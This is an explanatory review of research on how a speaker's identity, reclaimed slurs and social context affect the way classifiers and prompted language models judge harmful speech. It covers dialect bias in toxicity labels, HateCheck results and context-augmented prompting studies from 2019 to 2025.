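# How a speaker's identity and other social context change language models' judgements of harmful speech

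## Why the speaker can matter to whether words are harmful

Social media platforms use software to find posts that insult, threaten or degrade people. Increasingly, that software includes large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a post. Most such systems receive the text of the post but no information about who wrote it.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built the post "Dear GOD I wish I had another [SLUR] coworker" from a tweet whose author listed non-binary pronouns. [SLUR] stands for a slur against gender-queer people. If the speaker is ingroup, meaning they belong to the group the slur refers to, the post is a wish for company, and the slur applies to the speaker too. If the speaker is outgroup, meaning they don't belong to that group, "another"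 suggests that they already have such a coworker, and the post calls that person a slur, though it might also be a clumsy attempt at friendliness. A judge who sees only the text doesn't know which group the speaker belongs to and has to guess. The guess will tend to follow majority usage. Amironesei and Díaz (2023) argue in *Relationality and Offensive Speech* that without social cues, a reader or a model falls back on generalised norms of language, which often treat minority ways of speaking as improper.

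### What counts as harmful speech

Offensive language is the broadest of the usual categories. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, includes rudeness, profanity and hate speech in it. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, so abusing a man for his religion is hate speech, while calling him an idiot for his parking is only offensive. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes this link to group membership the defining feature.

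*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) draws much the same line between offensive language and hate speech. It identifies 14 recurring elements in 20 definitions taken from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots. Under this taxonomy, content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual is offensive language, and it becomes hate speech if the attack is also motivated by inherent characteristics attributed to the group.

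Toxicity is a looser idea. Perspective API, a tool from Google's technology group Jigsaw, did much to popularize the term. It gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition does not mention group membership. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day of service.

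Researchers who build datasets define harmful speech differently. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and concluded that most such datasets are incompatible because their makers used many different definitions for equivalent concepts. Two of the six differ on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without contempt. The first item on Waseem and Hovy's checklist for hate speech is that a tweet "uses a sexist or racial slur", which, read literally, covers every use by anyone. Davidson and colleagues allowed for people who use highly offensive terms "in a qualitatively different manner". The same friendly post could therefore be labelled hate speech in one dataset but not in the other, and a model scored on both would be marked wrong on one of them, whichever answer it gave.

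Definitions of harmful speech vary partly because they serve different purposes. Lawmakers regulate particular categories such as incitement, platforms need rules they can enforce across huge numbers of posts, and researchers want labels consistent enough to train a model on. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that the same utterance can therefore be legal, break a platform's rules, and be labelled toxic in one dataset but non-toxic in another, even if everyone applies their own definition consistently.

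The wording of a definition also affects how well models detect hate speech. Melis and colleagues gave three small models (Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, all now superseded) different definitions of hate speech and had them label 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. The effect differed between models. More detailed definitions sometimes led to fewer missed cases of hate and sometimes mostly to fewer false alarms. An effect of speaker identity measured under one definition may therefore not carry over to another, especially since some researchers, including Dorn and colleagues, write the speaker's group into the definition of harm itself.

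### Slurs, reclamation and mention

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi distinguishes insults, which denigrate people for something they do, from slurs, which denigrate people for something they are (Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*). This distinction explains why a slur aimed at one person also denigrates the whole group. Dorn and colleagues say that a slur both classifies someone and expresses a perspective on them, often disgust or hatred. A neutral word for the same group only classifies them.

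A reclaimed slur still classifies people as members of the same group, but it expresses a different perspective on them. Bianchi distinguishes two settings for reclamation. Among friends, a slur can work as banter or endearment, with no political purpose. In political appropriation, activists or artists deliberately turn the word against the people who coined it or used it as an insult. Gay and trans activists did this with "queer" around 1990, and the new use then spread to academics and later to the wider public.

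Bianchi proposed in 2014 that a speaker can use a slur without expressing contempt by echoing other people's use of it, an account that Jusińska (2021) sets out in detail in *Slur Reclamation*. The idea comes from Relevance Theory, which explains how listeners work out what speakers mean. In an echoic use, a speaker represents somebody else's thought and shows an attitude towards it. When the attitude is one of distance, the result is irony. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is a [SLUR]. Al commits himself to the claim that Tom is gay, but he attributes the contempt in the word to a homophobic norm, which he presents as stupid or shameful. For this to work, the listener must be able to recognise that distance, and Bianchi calls ingroup membership "strong evidence" that the speaker rejects the contempt.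 A stranger who overhears a straight friend use the word can't tell whether he rejects the contempt, even if he does so just as firmly.

On this account, a speaker's group membership is evidence that can mislead. Bianchi describes members of a minority using slurs against others in the same minority whom they accuse of betraying it. A system that treated all ingroup speakers as harmless would pass those slurs. The weight given to membership should also depend on the word. Robin Jeshion, whose rival theory Jusińska discusses, holds that a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning alongside the old one. When a group adopts the word as a public label of pride, as with "queer", outsiders may come to use it too, but when the word signals camaraderie under oppression, as with the n-word, the new meaning stays closed to them. Jusińska argues that Bianchi's and Jeshion's theories fit together, with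 ironic echoes early in reclamation and a settled new meaning later. If so, the speaker's identity should strongly affect a good judge's verdict for some slurs and hardly affect it for others, and an average over many slurs will hide that difference.

Quoting or discussing a slur differs from reclaiming it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, which means talking about the word or about somebody's use of it. One post in Dorn and colleagues' collection tells straight creators to "stop putting the word [SLUR] in" their shows. The sentence itself shows that the writer mentions the slur to object to it. Al reclaims the slur by using it, so checking for mentions would clear the post about television but not Al's use of the word.

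Models have had trouble even when a speaker only mentions hateful language. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) paired hateful statements with replies that repeat their language to rebut it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, labelled 8.89% of the rebuttals as hate speech. The rate was 12.15% when the original statement targeted Jewish people and 1.18% when it targeted women. When the researchers used a prompt that explained the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, gave examples and had the model reason step by step, the overall rate fell to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell from 80.00% to 77.61%. The improvement was worth the small loss, and it suggests that much of the problem came from what the original prompt left out.

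The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs are almost never tolerable, even when quoted. Experiments by Bianchi and two colleagues give this view a little support. People found a speaker who reported a slur less offensive than one who used it, but still somewhat offensive.

### Whose identity?

At least four identities are involved when someone judges the post about the coworker. The speaker is the person who wrote it. The target is the coworker, along with the group that the slur names. The listener is whoever reads it, perhaps the coworker or a friend of the speaker. The judge is the paid annotator, moderator or model that decides whether it is harmful.

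Experiments can vary the speaker, the target or the judge, and the results are easy to mix up. A prompt that begins "You are a gay man" and then asks for a verdict gives the model a persona, so it changes the judge. Swapping the slur for one against another group changes the target. Both changes may affect the model's verdicts, but neither tests whether the speaker's identity affects them. The terms "ingroup" and "outgroup" can also confuse, because they describe the speaker's relation to the target. A gay man is an ingroup speaker when he uses a slur for gay men, but an outgroup speaker when he uses one for a group he doesn't belong to.

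Berezin and colleagues give the most weight to the listener. They write that most detectors compute y = f(x), where x is the text and y the label, and that a common fix is to add context C, such as the speaker or the conversation so far, giving y = f(x, C). They think this is still wrong because it treats toxicity as a fixed property of the text that context only helps to detect. They propose judging an event (x, C, a), which adds a particular audience a. Toxicity then depends on how far that audience perceives a violation of its norms and how much stress the violation causes, and it is zero if either is missing. For example, a vicious message in Chinese scores low when sent to someone who cannot read Chinese, whatever its author intended.

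That last result will seem odd to many moderators, and the three researchers acknowledge that platforms rarely have any measure of a reader's stress. Part of their argument doesn't depend on stress, though. If the speaker helps determine whether a post is harmful, a dataset needs a reference label (the human verdict against which researchers score a model) for each pairing of text and speaker, rather than one per text. People would have to supply those labels, and members of a targeted group do not always agree about a reclaimed slur.

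### Classifiers and prompted models

In practice, two kinds of system judge whether posts are harmful. One is a trained classifier, which learns from examples. People label thousands of posts as harmful or harmless, and the program finds patterns that distinguish the two groups. It then gives each new post a score, and the platform flags posts that score above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" that guided the labellers. If the labellers did not know who wrote the posts, their guesses about the speakers influenced the labels, and the classifier learned those guesses.

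A prompted language model works from instructions. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier has to be retrained. The developer can also add a marker such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post" to the prompt and say in the policy what difference it should make. A text-only classifier would score that marker as part of the post.

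OpenAI reports that its policy-reading models, though flexible, are slow and expensive to run on everything and can perform worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to a reasoning model. If a platform handled slurs this way, the reasoning model could use information about the speaker to clear a harmless post that had been flagged, but abuse that the first classifier missed would never reach the reasoning model.

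### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a test set holds 200 posts that contain slurs. Human judges, who know each post's author, call 80 of the posts harmful and 120 harmless. A model flags 90.

| Reference label | Model flags the post | Model passes the post | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

This is a confusion matrix, and the usual measures all come out of it. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, 60 of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags, 60 of 80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one:

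F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

The same calculation for the harmless posts gives 0.78, and macro F1, the average over both classes, is 0.74. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, which is 30 of 120, or 25%.

None of these figures shows whose posts are misjudged. If ingroup speakers wrote 40 of the 120 harmless posts, and 24 of the 30 wrongly flagged as harmful, their false positive rate is 60%, compared with 7.5% for everyone else and 25% overall.

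Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of posts in the test set that are harmful, which is 40% here. If only 20 of the 200 posts were harmful and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, it would flag 15 harmful posts and 45 harmless ones. Precision would drop to 0.25 and F1 to 0.38. Base rates in real datasets differ by more than this. In the six datasets that Fortuna and colleagues compared, the share of texts labelled harmful in some way ran from about 10% of a set of Wikipedia comments to about 83% of Davidson's tweets. An F1 for ingroup speakers, few of whose posts may be harmful, is therefore hard to compare with one for outgroup speakers unless the base rates are known.

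A platform may hide or delete the posts that caused the 30 false alarms. When the people posting are members of a targeted group using words the group has reclaimed, the system silences those it is meant to protect. MultiPRIDE's *Introduction to the Task* gives this danger as a reason for holding a 2026 competition on detecting reclaimed slurs. Dorn and colleagues add that online spaces are often vital to gender-queer people who have little support where they live. The 20 misses do a different kind of harm. Bianchi cites research that links racial insults and slurs to effects ranging from nightmares to post-traumatic stress and suicide, and experiments in which people who overheard an ethnic slur then judged members of the targeted group more harshly.

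A model can always reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse. If it passed every post marked as an ingroup member's, its false positive rate for those speakers would fall to zero, but it would also miss any abuse they wrote.

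## Text-only classifiers and the first tests of speaker information, 2019 to 2021

From 2019 to 2021, several research teams found that classifiers trained on text alone flagged minority speakers' posts too often. A few also tested what changed when people or classifiers were given information beyond the text. Some of these classifiers added up weights for individual words, while others were neural networks such as BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Newer models have superseded all of them, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. Researchers have since turned to prompted models. For example, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied tests designed for hate speech classifiers to a chatbot.

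### Dialect and toxicity labels

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, once scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such errors in the tweets that researchers used to train classifiers.

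Sap's team examined two widely used datasets labelled by crowdworkers. Davidson's 2017 dataset holds about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other, published by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues in 2018, holds about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Twitter users rarely state their race, so the team used dialect as a proxy. An existing model, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE).

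Tweets that were more likely to be in AAE tended to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" more often. The correlation was 0.42 with the "offensive" label in Davidson's data and 0.36 with "abusive" in Founta's, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with "hate speech" in Davidson's data was slightly negative (−0.06), so the association was mainly with the milder labels. These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong, because both datasets came from searches for tweets containing particular words, and the AAE tweets found this way may have been ruder than most.

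Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its errors by dialect. The one trained on Davidson's data wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, meaning language typical of areas with mostly white residents. With Founta's data, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier also missed more of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam. It classified 30.5% of them as normal, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

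Overall accuracy did not show this. The Davidson classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, probably because crowdworkers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier mostly did the same. The false positive rates may be too low, since they take the crowdworkers' labels as correct. If a worker mistook a friendly AAE tweet for an offensive one and the classifier did too, the mistake was not counted as a false positive.

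The gap also appeared in tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The Davidson classifier gave African American authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, and white authors' tweets 13.5%. The gap between dialects was larger in a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. Many African Americans write in AAE on Twitter only sometimes or never, and a text-only classifier can respond to a speaker's race only as far as it shows in the words.

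Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found much the same in five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap's team used. They trained a simple word-weighting classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned English. The classifier trained on Davidson's 2017 data labelled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 1.9% of the white-aligned ones. The five datasets had eleven harmful or unwanted categories in total, and the Black-aligned rate was significantly higher in nine of them. Nobody had checked whether these tweets were harmful, so the figures don't show how many were wrongly flagged. However, the researchers had expected racist speech and hate speech to be more common in the white-aligned tweets, so a real difference in behaviour is an unlikely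 explanation for the hate speech gap.

### How labels made without context create the bias

The problem starts with how researchers choose tweets. Hate speech is rare, so they search for it with lists of suspect words. Davidson and colleagues explain that the 2017 dataset contained too much AAE because some words on the search list were common both on Twitter and in that dialect.

Crowdworkers label each tweet without knowing who wrote it. A worker who doesn't speak the dialect is likely to read a reclaimed slur as an ordinary one. Because the word appears in many tweets labelled harmful, the classifier learns to give it a heavy weight, which it applies no matter who is speaking.

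Davidson and colleagues showed how strongly a single word could affect a classifier's judgement. They compared Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets containing the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 91.2% of the Black-aligned tweets and 93.0% of the white-aligned ones as hateful. Despite these similar rates, the effect on the two groups of speakers was very unequal, because the word was fifteen times as common in Black-aligned tweets overall.

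Crowdworkers' harsher labels for AAE seem to have depended on many words together, not on that word alone. Sap and colleagues removed each word in turn from the data and recalculated the correlations with dialect. Removing the "-a" variant and its plural lowered the correlation with Founta's "hateful" label from 0.14 to 0.05, but slightly raised the correlation with "abusive", to 0.38.

Better labels would only partly solve the problem. For a given text x, the most that a text-only classifier can learn is an average over the people who might have written it:

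P(harmful | x) = P(harmful | x, ingroup) × P(ingroup | x) + P(harmful | x, outgroup) × P(outgroup | x)

Suppose that ingroup speakers write 80% of the tweets with a certain wording and never mean harm by it, while 90% of the outgroup speakers' tweets with that wording are abusive. With correct labels, the classifier learns a probability of 0.18 and passes all the tweets, including the abusive ones. If the labellers assume every speaker is from the outgroup, it learns 0.9 and flags them all. Correct labels would keep the ingroup speakers from being flagged, but the classifier would still need to know who was speaking to catch the abuse as well.

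Using labellers with more expertise doesn't seem to be enough either. One of the five datasets had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

### Telling people who probably wrote the tweet

Sap and colleagues also tested whether people would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the speaker. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets chosen to cover both dialects and all the label categories. Each worker answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

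Different workers rated the tweets in each of three conditions, with five ratings per tweet. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, 143 workers also saw a line such as "which our AI system thinks is in African American English". In the race condition, 81 workers read that the tweet came from a user who was "likely Black/African American", which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Workers could mark either guess as wrong. Researchers later put the same kind of explicit marker into prompts for language models.

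| Share of "yes" ratings for AAE tweets | Control | Dialect given | Likely race given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Each marker reduced the mean rating of offensiveness to anyone from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale where "no" was 0, "maybe" was 0.5 and "yes" was 1. Both differences were highly significant. Only the race marker had a significant effect on ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

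The experiment shows that the missing information mattered to the labels, but not how much of the change came from the marker itself. In both marked conditions, the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that the n-word variant and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. The examples in the race condition included a tweet by a Black author that used the n-word and was already marked as not toxic. The workers may have learned about the dialect, or they may have worked out which answer the researchers wanted. Sap's team also suggest that the workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may have adjusted their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

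The results also don't show whether the new ratings were more accurate. The researchers had no independent judgements from AAE speakers on each tweet, and some of the tweets may have been abusive regardless of who wrote them. Workers would produce the same drop whether they became more lenient towards every tweet marked as AAE or learned to recognise friendly uses. Distinguishing the two would require tweets by Black authors that other Black readers considered abusive.

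### Drag queens and reclaimed slurs

A community's speech can look harmful to outsiders for reasons other than dialect. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective had sometimes failed to recognise that conventionally offensive words meant something else in LGBTQ speech.

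One of these tweets, "So proud of this b*tch," congratulates a friend on a television appearance. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, in which the context cancels the insult. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* that mock impoliteness also builds solidarity among queer people and helps them withstand real attacks.

The comparison with white nationalists partly reflects the fact that Perspective scores rudeness. A white nationalist who argues politely that some races are inferior can get a low score. Perspective could therefore have ranked the two groups this way even if it had correctly identified every joke, though the friendly tweets still did not deserve high scores.

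Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested reclaimed slurs more directly in *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test cases sorted into 29 tests of one ability each. They wrote the cases and kept only those on which at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label. The reclaimed-slur test has 81 cases, such as "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room", all labelled non-hateful. A separate test has 144 cases that use slurs hatefully.

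The team tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021: Perspective, a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson's 2017 data and one on Founta's. The table shows the share of cases each system flagged, calculated from its accuracy.

| System | Hateful slurs flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, Davidson data | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| BERT, Founta data | 41.0% | 66.7% |
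| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% |

None of the four systems flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not contain the same mix of slurs, but it gives no sign that any of the systems could distinguish the two uses. SiftNinja missed 91% of all the hateful content in HateCheck, yet it flagged four fifths of the reclaimed slurs. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned crude keyword rules. All four handled ordinary profanity better than slurs, passing at least 98% of the harmless cases that contained it.

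Results for single slurs depended heavily on the training data. BERT trained on Davidson's data correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word variant as non-hateful, while BERT trained on Founta's data, Perspective and SiftNinja classified none of them correctly. Davidson's crowdworkers could choose "offensive" instead of "hate speech", and many did so for tweets with that word. Röttger's team counted "offensive" as non-hateful when they trained BERT, which probably explains its success. The Davidson-trained model still flagged every reclaimed use of two slurs for gay men, so it had apparently learned to accept one word without learning to recognise reclamation.

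HateCheck doesn't test whether a system can use information about the speaker. Röttger and colleagues left out anything that depended on context beyond the text, and annotators agreed on the labels for reclaimed slurs because the sentences themselves sound friendly or proud. That selection would have excluded a reclaimed slur whose meaning depends on the speaker. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

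### Showing the preceding comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested whether supplying missing context helped. They used the preceding comment in a conversation, which is easier to obtain than a speaker's identity. Their sample was 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers judged each comment alone, and another group also saw the discussion's title and the comment before it.

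With context, the verdict changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. That is a large change relative to the small number of comments considered toxic. Workers without context called 11 comments toxic. Those with context cleared 4 of the 11 and added 9 others, for a total of 16. So more than half of the comments they considered toxic had looked harmless without context.

Some of those changes may be noise. Each verdict was the rounded average of three people's ratings, so one person could change it, and the two verdicts on each comment came from different people. The researchers didn't have a second group judge the comments without context, which would have shown how many verdicts change even without added context. The overall rise in toxic verdicts was statistically significant, though, and it recurred in a larger set, where 0.6% of 10,000 comments shown alone were judged toxic, compared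 with 1.5% of 10,000 others shown in context.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used the larger set to train classifiers with and without the preceding comment. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. BERT reached 73.5% either way. Perspective, which they could not retrain, rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when they pasted the preceding comment in front of the target comment, but the difference was not significant.

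The researchers' explanation is that comments whose toxicity depends on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the score much. The test data support this explanation, since each round of testing used about 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 were toxic. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real improvement, so it is weak evidence that context is useless to a classifier. It also provides little evidence about slurs, because the comments were a random sample of Wikipedia discussions. The researchers note that context may matter more in conversations that refer to frequently abused communities.

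### Adding the author to the classifier

A few researchers had already given classifiers information about the author. *Who are the haters?* (Hilte, Markov and colleagues, 2023) reviews three attempts. Waseem and Hovy added the author's gender to the text of tweets in 2016, and performance improved slightly. Qian and colleagues built a profile of each author from earlier posts and from similar posts by other people. Mishra and colleagues used the author's social network, on the theory that people who post hate tend to form groups. Both additions also improved performance.

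All three studies used information about the author to predict hate, and none tested whether the same words mean something different when another speaker uses them. Gender can improve predictions simply because men post more hate, even if the classifier learns nothing about how men and women use particular words. In Hilte and colleagues' own collection of English Facebook comments on news about migrants and LGBT people, 43% of men's comments were hateful, compared with 31% of women's.

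Author information can also help by identifying a few prolific offenders. Sap and colleagues point out that in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single user wrote 99% of the racist ones. Any feature that helps a classifier pick out those accounts will improve its score on that dataset, but it may be useless elsewhere. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* describes a similar weakness in text classifiers, whose scores fell sharply when researchers tested them on a dataset they weren't trained on.

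For reclaimed slurs, this use of gender could even be harmful. If a classifier adds a fixed amount to every man's score, a gay man who jokes with his friends becomes more likely to be flagged because other men post hate. To do better, the classifier would have to consider the speaker's group together with the group the slur names.

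## Adding setting, place and audience to the model's input, 2023 to 2025

Developers can describe the speaker and the setting to a prompted language model in ordinary words, such as by writing "a teacher said this to a student" above the post. Researchers began testing such prompts in 2023. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), for example, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI, the written rules of 95 Reddit communities so that it could judge comments by each community's standards. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the models tested in these years.

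Free-text context can give away the reference label, a problem called label leakage. If a prompt says that a remark came from "a racist heckler", a model can label the remark harmful from that description alone. Its score then rises even though it interprets the remark no better than before. One way to check for leakage is to give the model the context without the remark. If the model still scores well, the context contained much of the answer.

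### The fields of a COBRA frame

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a format for describing a statement in its social setting. Each frame has a statement, three fields of context (situation, speaker and listener) and seven fields that explain the statement's meaning and effects. The table paraphrases one frame that the researchers wrote by hand.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
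| Statement | "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women" |
| Situation | A conversation about hiring at work |
| Speaker | A man |
| Listener | Other coworkers |
| Intent | To avoid hiring underqualified people, which he fears gender quotas will cause |
| Target group | Women, including women who apply |
| Power dynamics | He is a man on the hiring side, and they are women seeking jobs |
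| Implication | Women who apply cannot be as qualified as men |
| Emotional reaction | Anger and disappointment, or doubts about their own qualifications |
| Cognitive reaction | Feeling less welcome and avoiding such jobs |
| Offensiveness | Microaggression |

A microaggression is a remark that slights a group, often unintentionally. The format can record microaggressions because it separates intent from implication. The man in the example wants to protect standards, but a woman who hears him may conclude that he expects her to be worse at the job.

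The researchers built a collection of 32,582 frames, mostly by machine. They took 13,000 statements tagged as offensive from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written remarks about minority groups. GPT-3.5 generated three contexts for each statement and filled in the seven explanation fields for each one. In a sample of 500 contexts, at least two of three annotators found 92% plausible. In a sample of 567 frames, at least two of three annotators judged 97% of the explanations likely, and all three agreed on 84%.

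Most people who read the frames thought they made sense. That doesn't establish how real listeners would react, because GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions of the speaker, the listener and the listener's hurt feelings.

### Explanations with and without context

Zhou and colleagues trained Google's FLAN-T5 further on the frames to create CHARM, a model that fills in the explanation fields. People accepted 66.5% of the explanations from a version that never saw any context, 75.5% from one that had context in both training and testing, and 70.8% from one that had context only in training. About half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training on examples with context, rather than from seeing context during testing. However, the third version's explanations had the least word overlap with GPT-3.5's on an automatic measure, so this split is uncertain.

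The comparison's design also favoured a model that had seen the context, because annotators judged whether an explanation fitted the statement in its context, and a model that hadn't seen the context had to guess it. For instance, only a model that has been told about a teacher and a student can reliably mention the power difference between them. CHARM clearly used information from the context in its explanations, but this test didn't measure whether the context improved its verdicts on harm.

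### One statement in opposite contexts

A second test did measure verdicts. The researchers collected 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 write one harmless and one offensive context for each. It produced both for 982 of them. One handwritten example used to guide it was "Wow, your English is really good!" In the harmless context, an English teacher says this to a student after an oral exam, and in the offensive one, a white person says it to a non-white colleague.

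Three annotators rated every statement in both contexts. The final test used the 172 statements on which all three agreed, which gave 344 pairings of statement and context, half of them harmful. A model that isn't given the context must give the same answer to both pairings of a statement, so it gets exactly half right. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

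| Model | Accuracy | Harmful pairings flagged | Harmless pairings flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CHARM (3 billion parameters), no context | 50.0% | 72.3% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | 99.4% | 89% |
| CHARM (3 billion parameters), with context | 66.5% | 98.8% | 66% |
| CHARM (11 billion parameters), with context | 71.4% | 96.5% | 54% |

Context helped, but even the best model flagged more than half of the remarks paired with harmless contexts. GPT-3.5 flagged 89% of them, although it had generated those contexts. In one, a professor told a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!" GPT-3.5's explanation was that the remark implied something about people of colour, although the context did not mention them.

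The accuracy figures may also be partly due to leakage, since GPT-3.5 wrote each context to fit a label. Workplaces made up 27.5% of the contexts that annotators found more offensive, but only 5.8% of the less offensive ones. For families, the shares were 2.9% and 11.4%. At these shares, a rule that ignored the statement and called a pairing harmful only if it was set at work would be right about 61% of the time. That would be more accurate than GPT-3.5 and fairly close to the smaller CHARM model, though the shares may differ somewhat among the 344 pairings in the final test.

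Some of this is legitimate, because a remark about someone's looks often is worse from a boss than from a sister. CHARM also wasn't trained on these pairings, so it can't have learned their patterns from them. But Zhou and colleagues did not report how well a model does when given only the context, not the remark. Without that figure, nobody can tell how far CHARM judged the effect of a setting on a particular remark and how far it had just learned to treat remarks at work as risky.

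The contexts also changed several things at once. In the handwritten pair for "How are you doin' my [SLUR]?", the harmless version has two Black men who have been friends for years, and the offensive one has a white man addressing a Black man he has just met. A model could judge both correctly from the friendship alone, without using race. To isolate the effect of the speaker's identity, researchers have to hold everything else constant, as a team did in 2024 by adding identity statements to posts with reclaimed slurs.

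### Naming a country or a language

In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) added much shorter cues to existing posts before giving the posts to GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5. One dataset held 1,580 English posts, each labelled by people from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore. They put "The following statement was made in" and the name of a country before each post. They measured the model's agreement with that country's annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

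Naming the country in the input made FLAN-T5 agree more with annotators from all five countries, with the largest effect for South Africa. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with the American, British and Australian annotators than with the South African and Singaporean ones.

The cue gives the speaker's location, but the labels came from readers in that country. The experiment also paired the same posts with all five countries, so most of the stated locations must have been false. If naming Singapore moves a verdict towards those of Singaporean readers, the model is probably using the country name as a hint about the audience. This hint is informative without leaking the label, and a platform that wants to follow local standards could find it useful. But the experiment can't show whether a speaker's true location changes what a post means.

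The effect of the language cue is harder to explain. Masud and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that a post was in Arabic, French, German or Hindi, which was already clear from the post. Agreement with the human labels still rose, from 0.58 to 0.66 for Arabic and from 0.24 to 0.37 for Hindi. French gained about as much as Arabic, and German gained less. Since the cue added no information, the improvement must have come from how the model reacted to the prompt. One possible cause is the scoring method. The researchers reduced each score in proportion to the share of unusable answers, so a prompt that produced fewer unusable answers would score better even if the verdicts were no more accurate. GPT-3.5 gave 222 unusable answers for 500 posts when the whole prompt was in Arabic and had no language cue.

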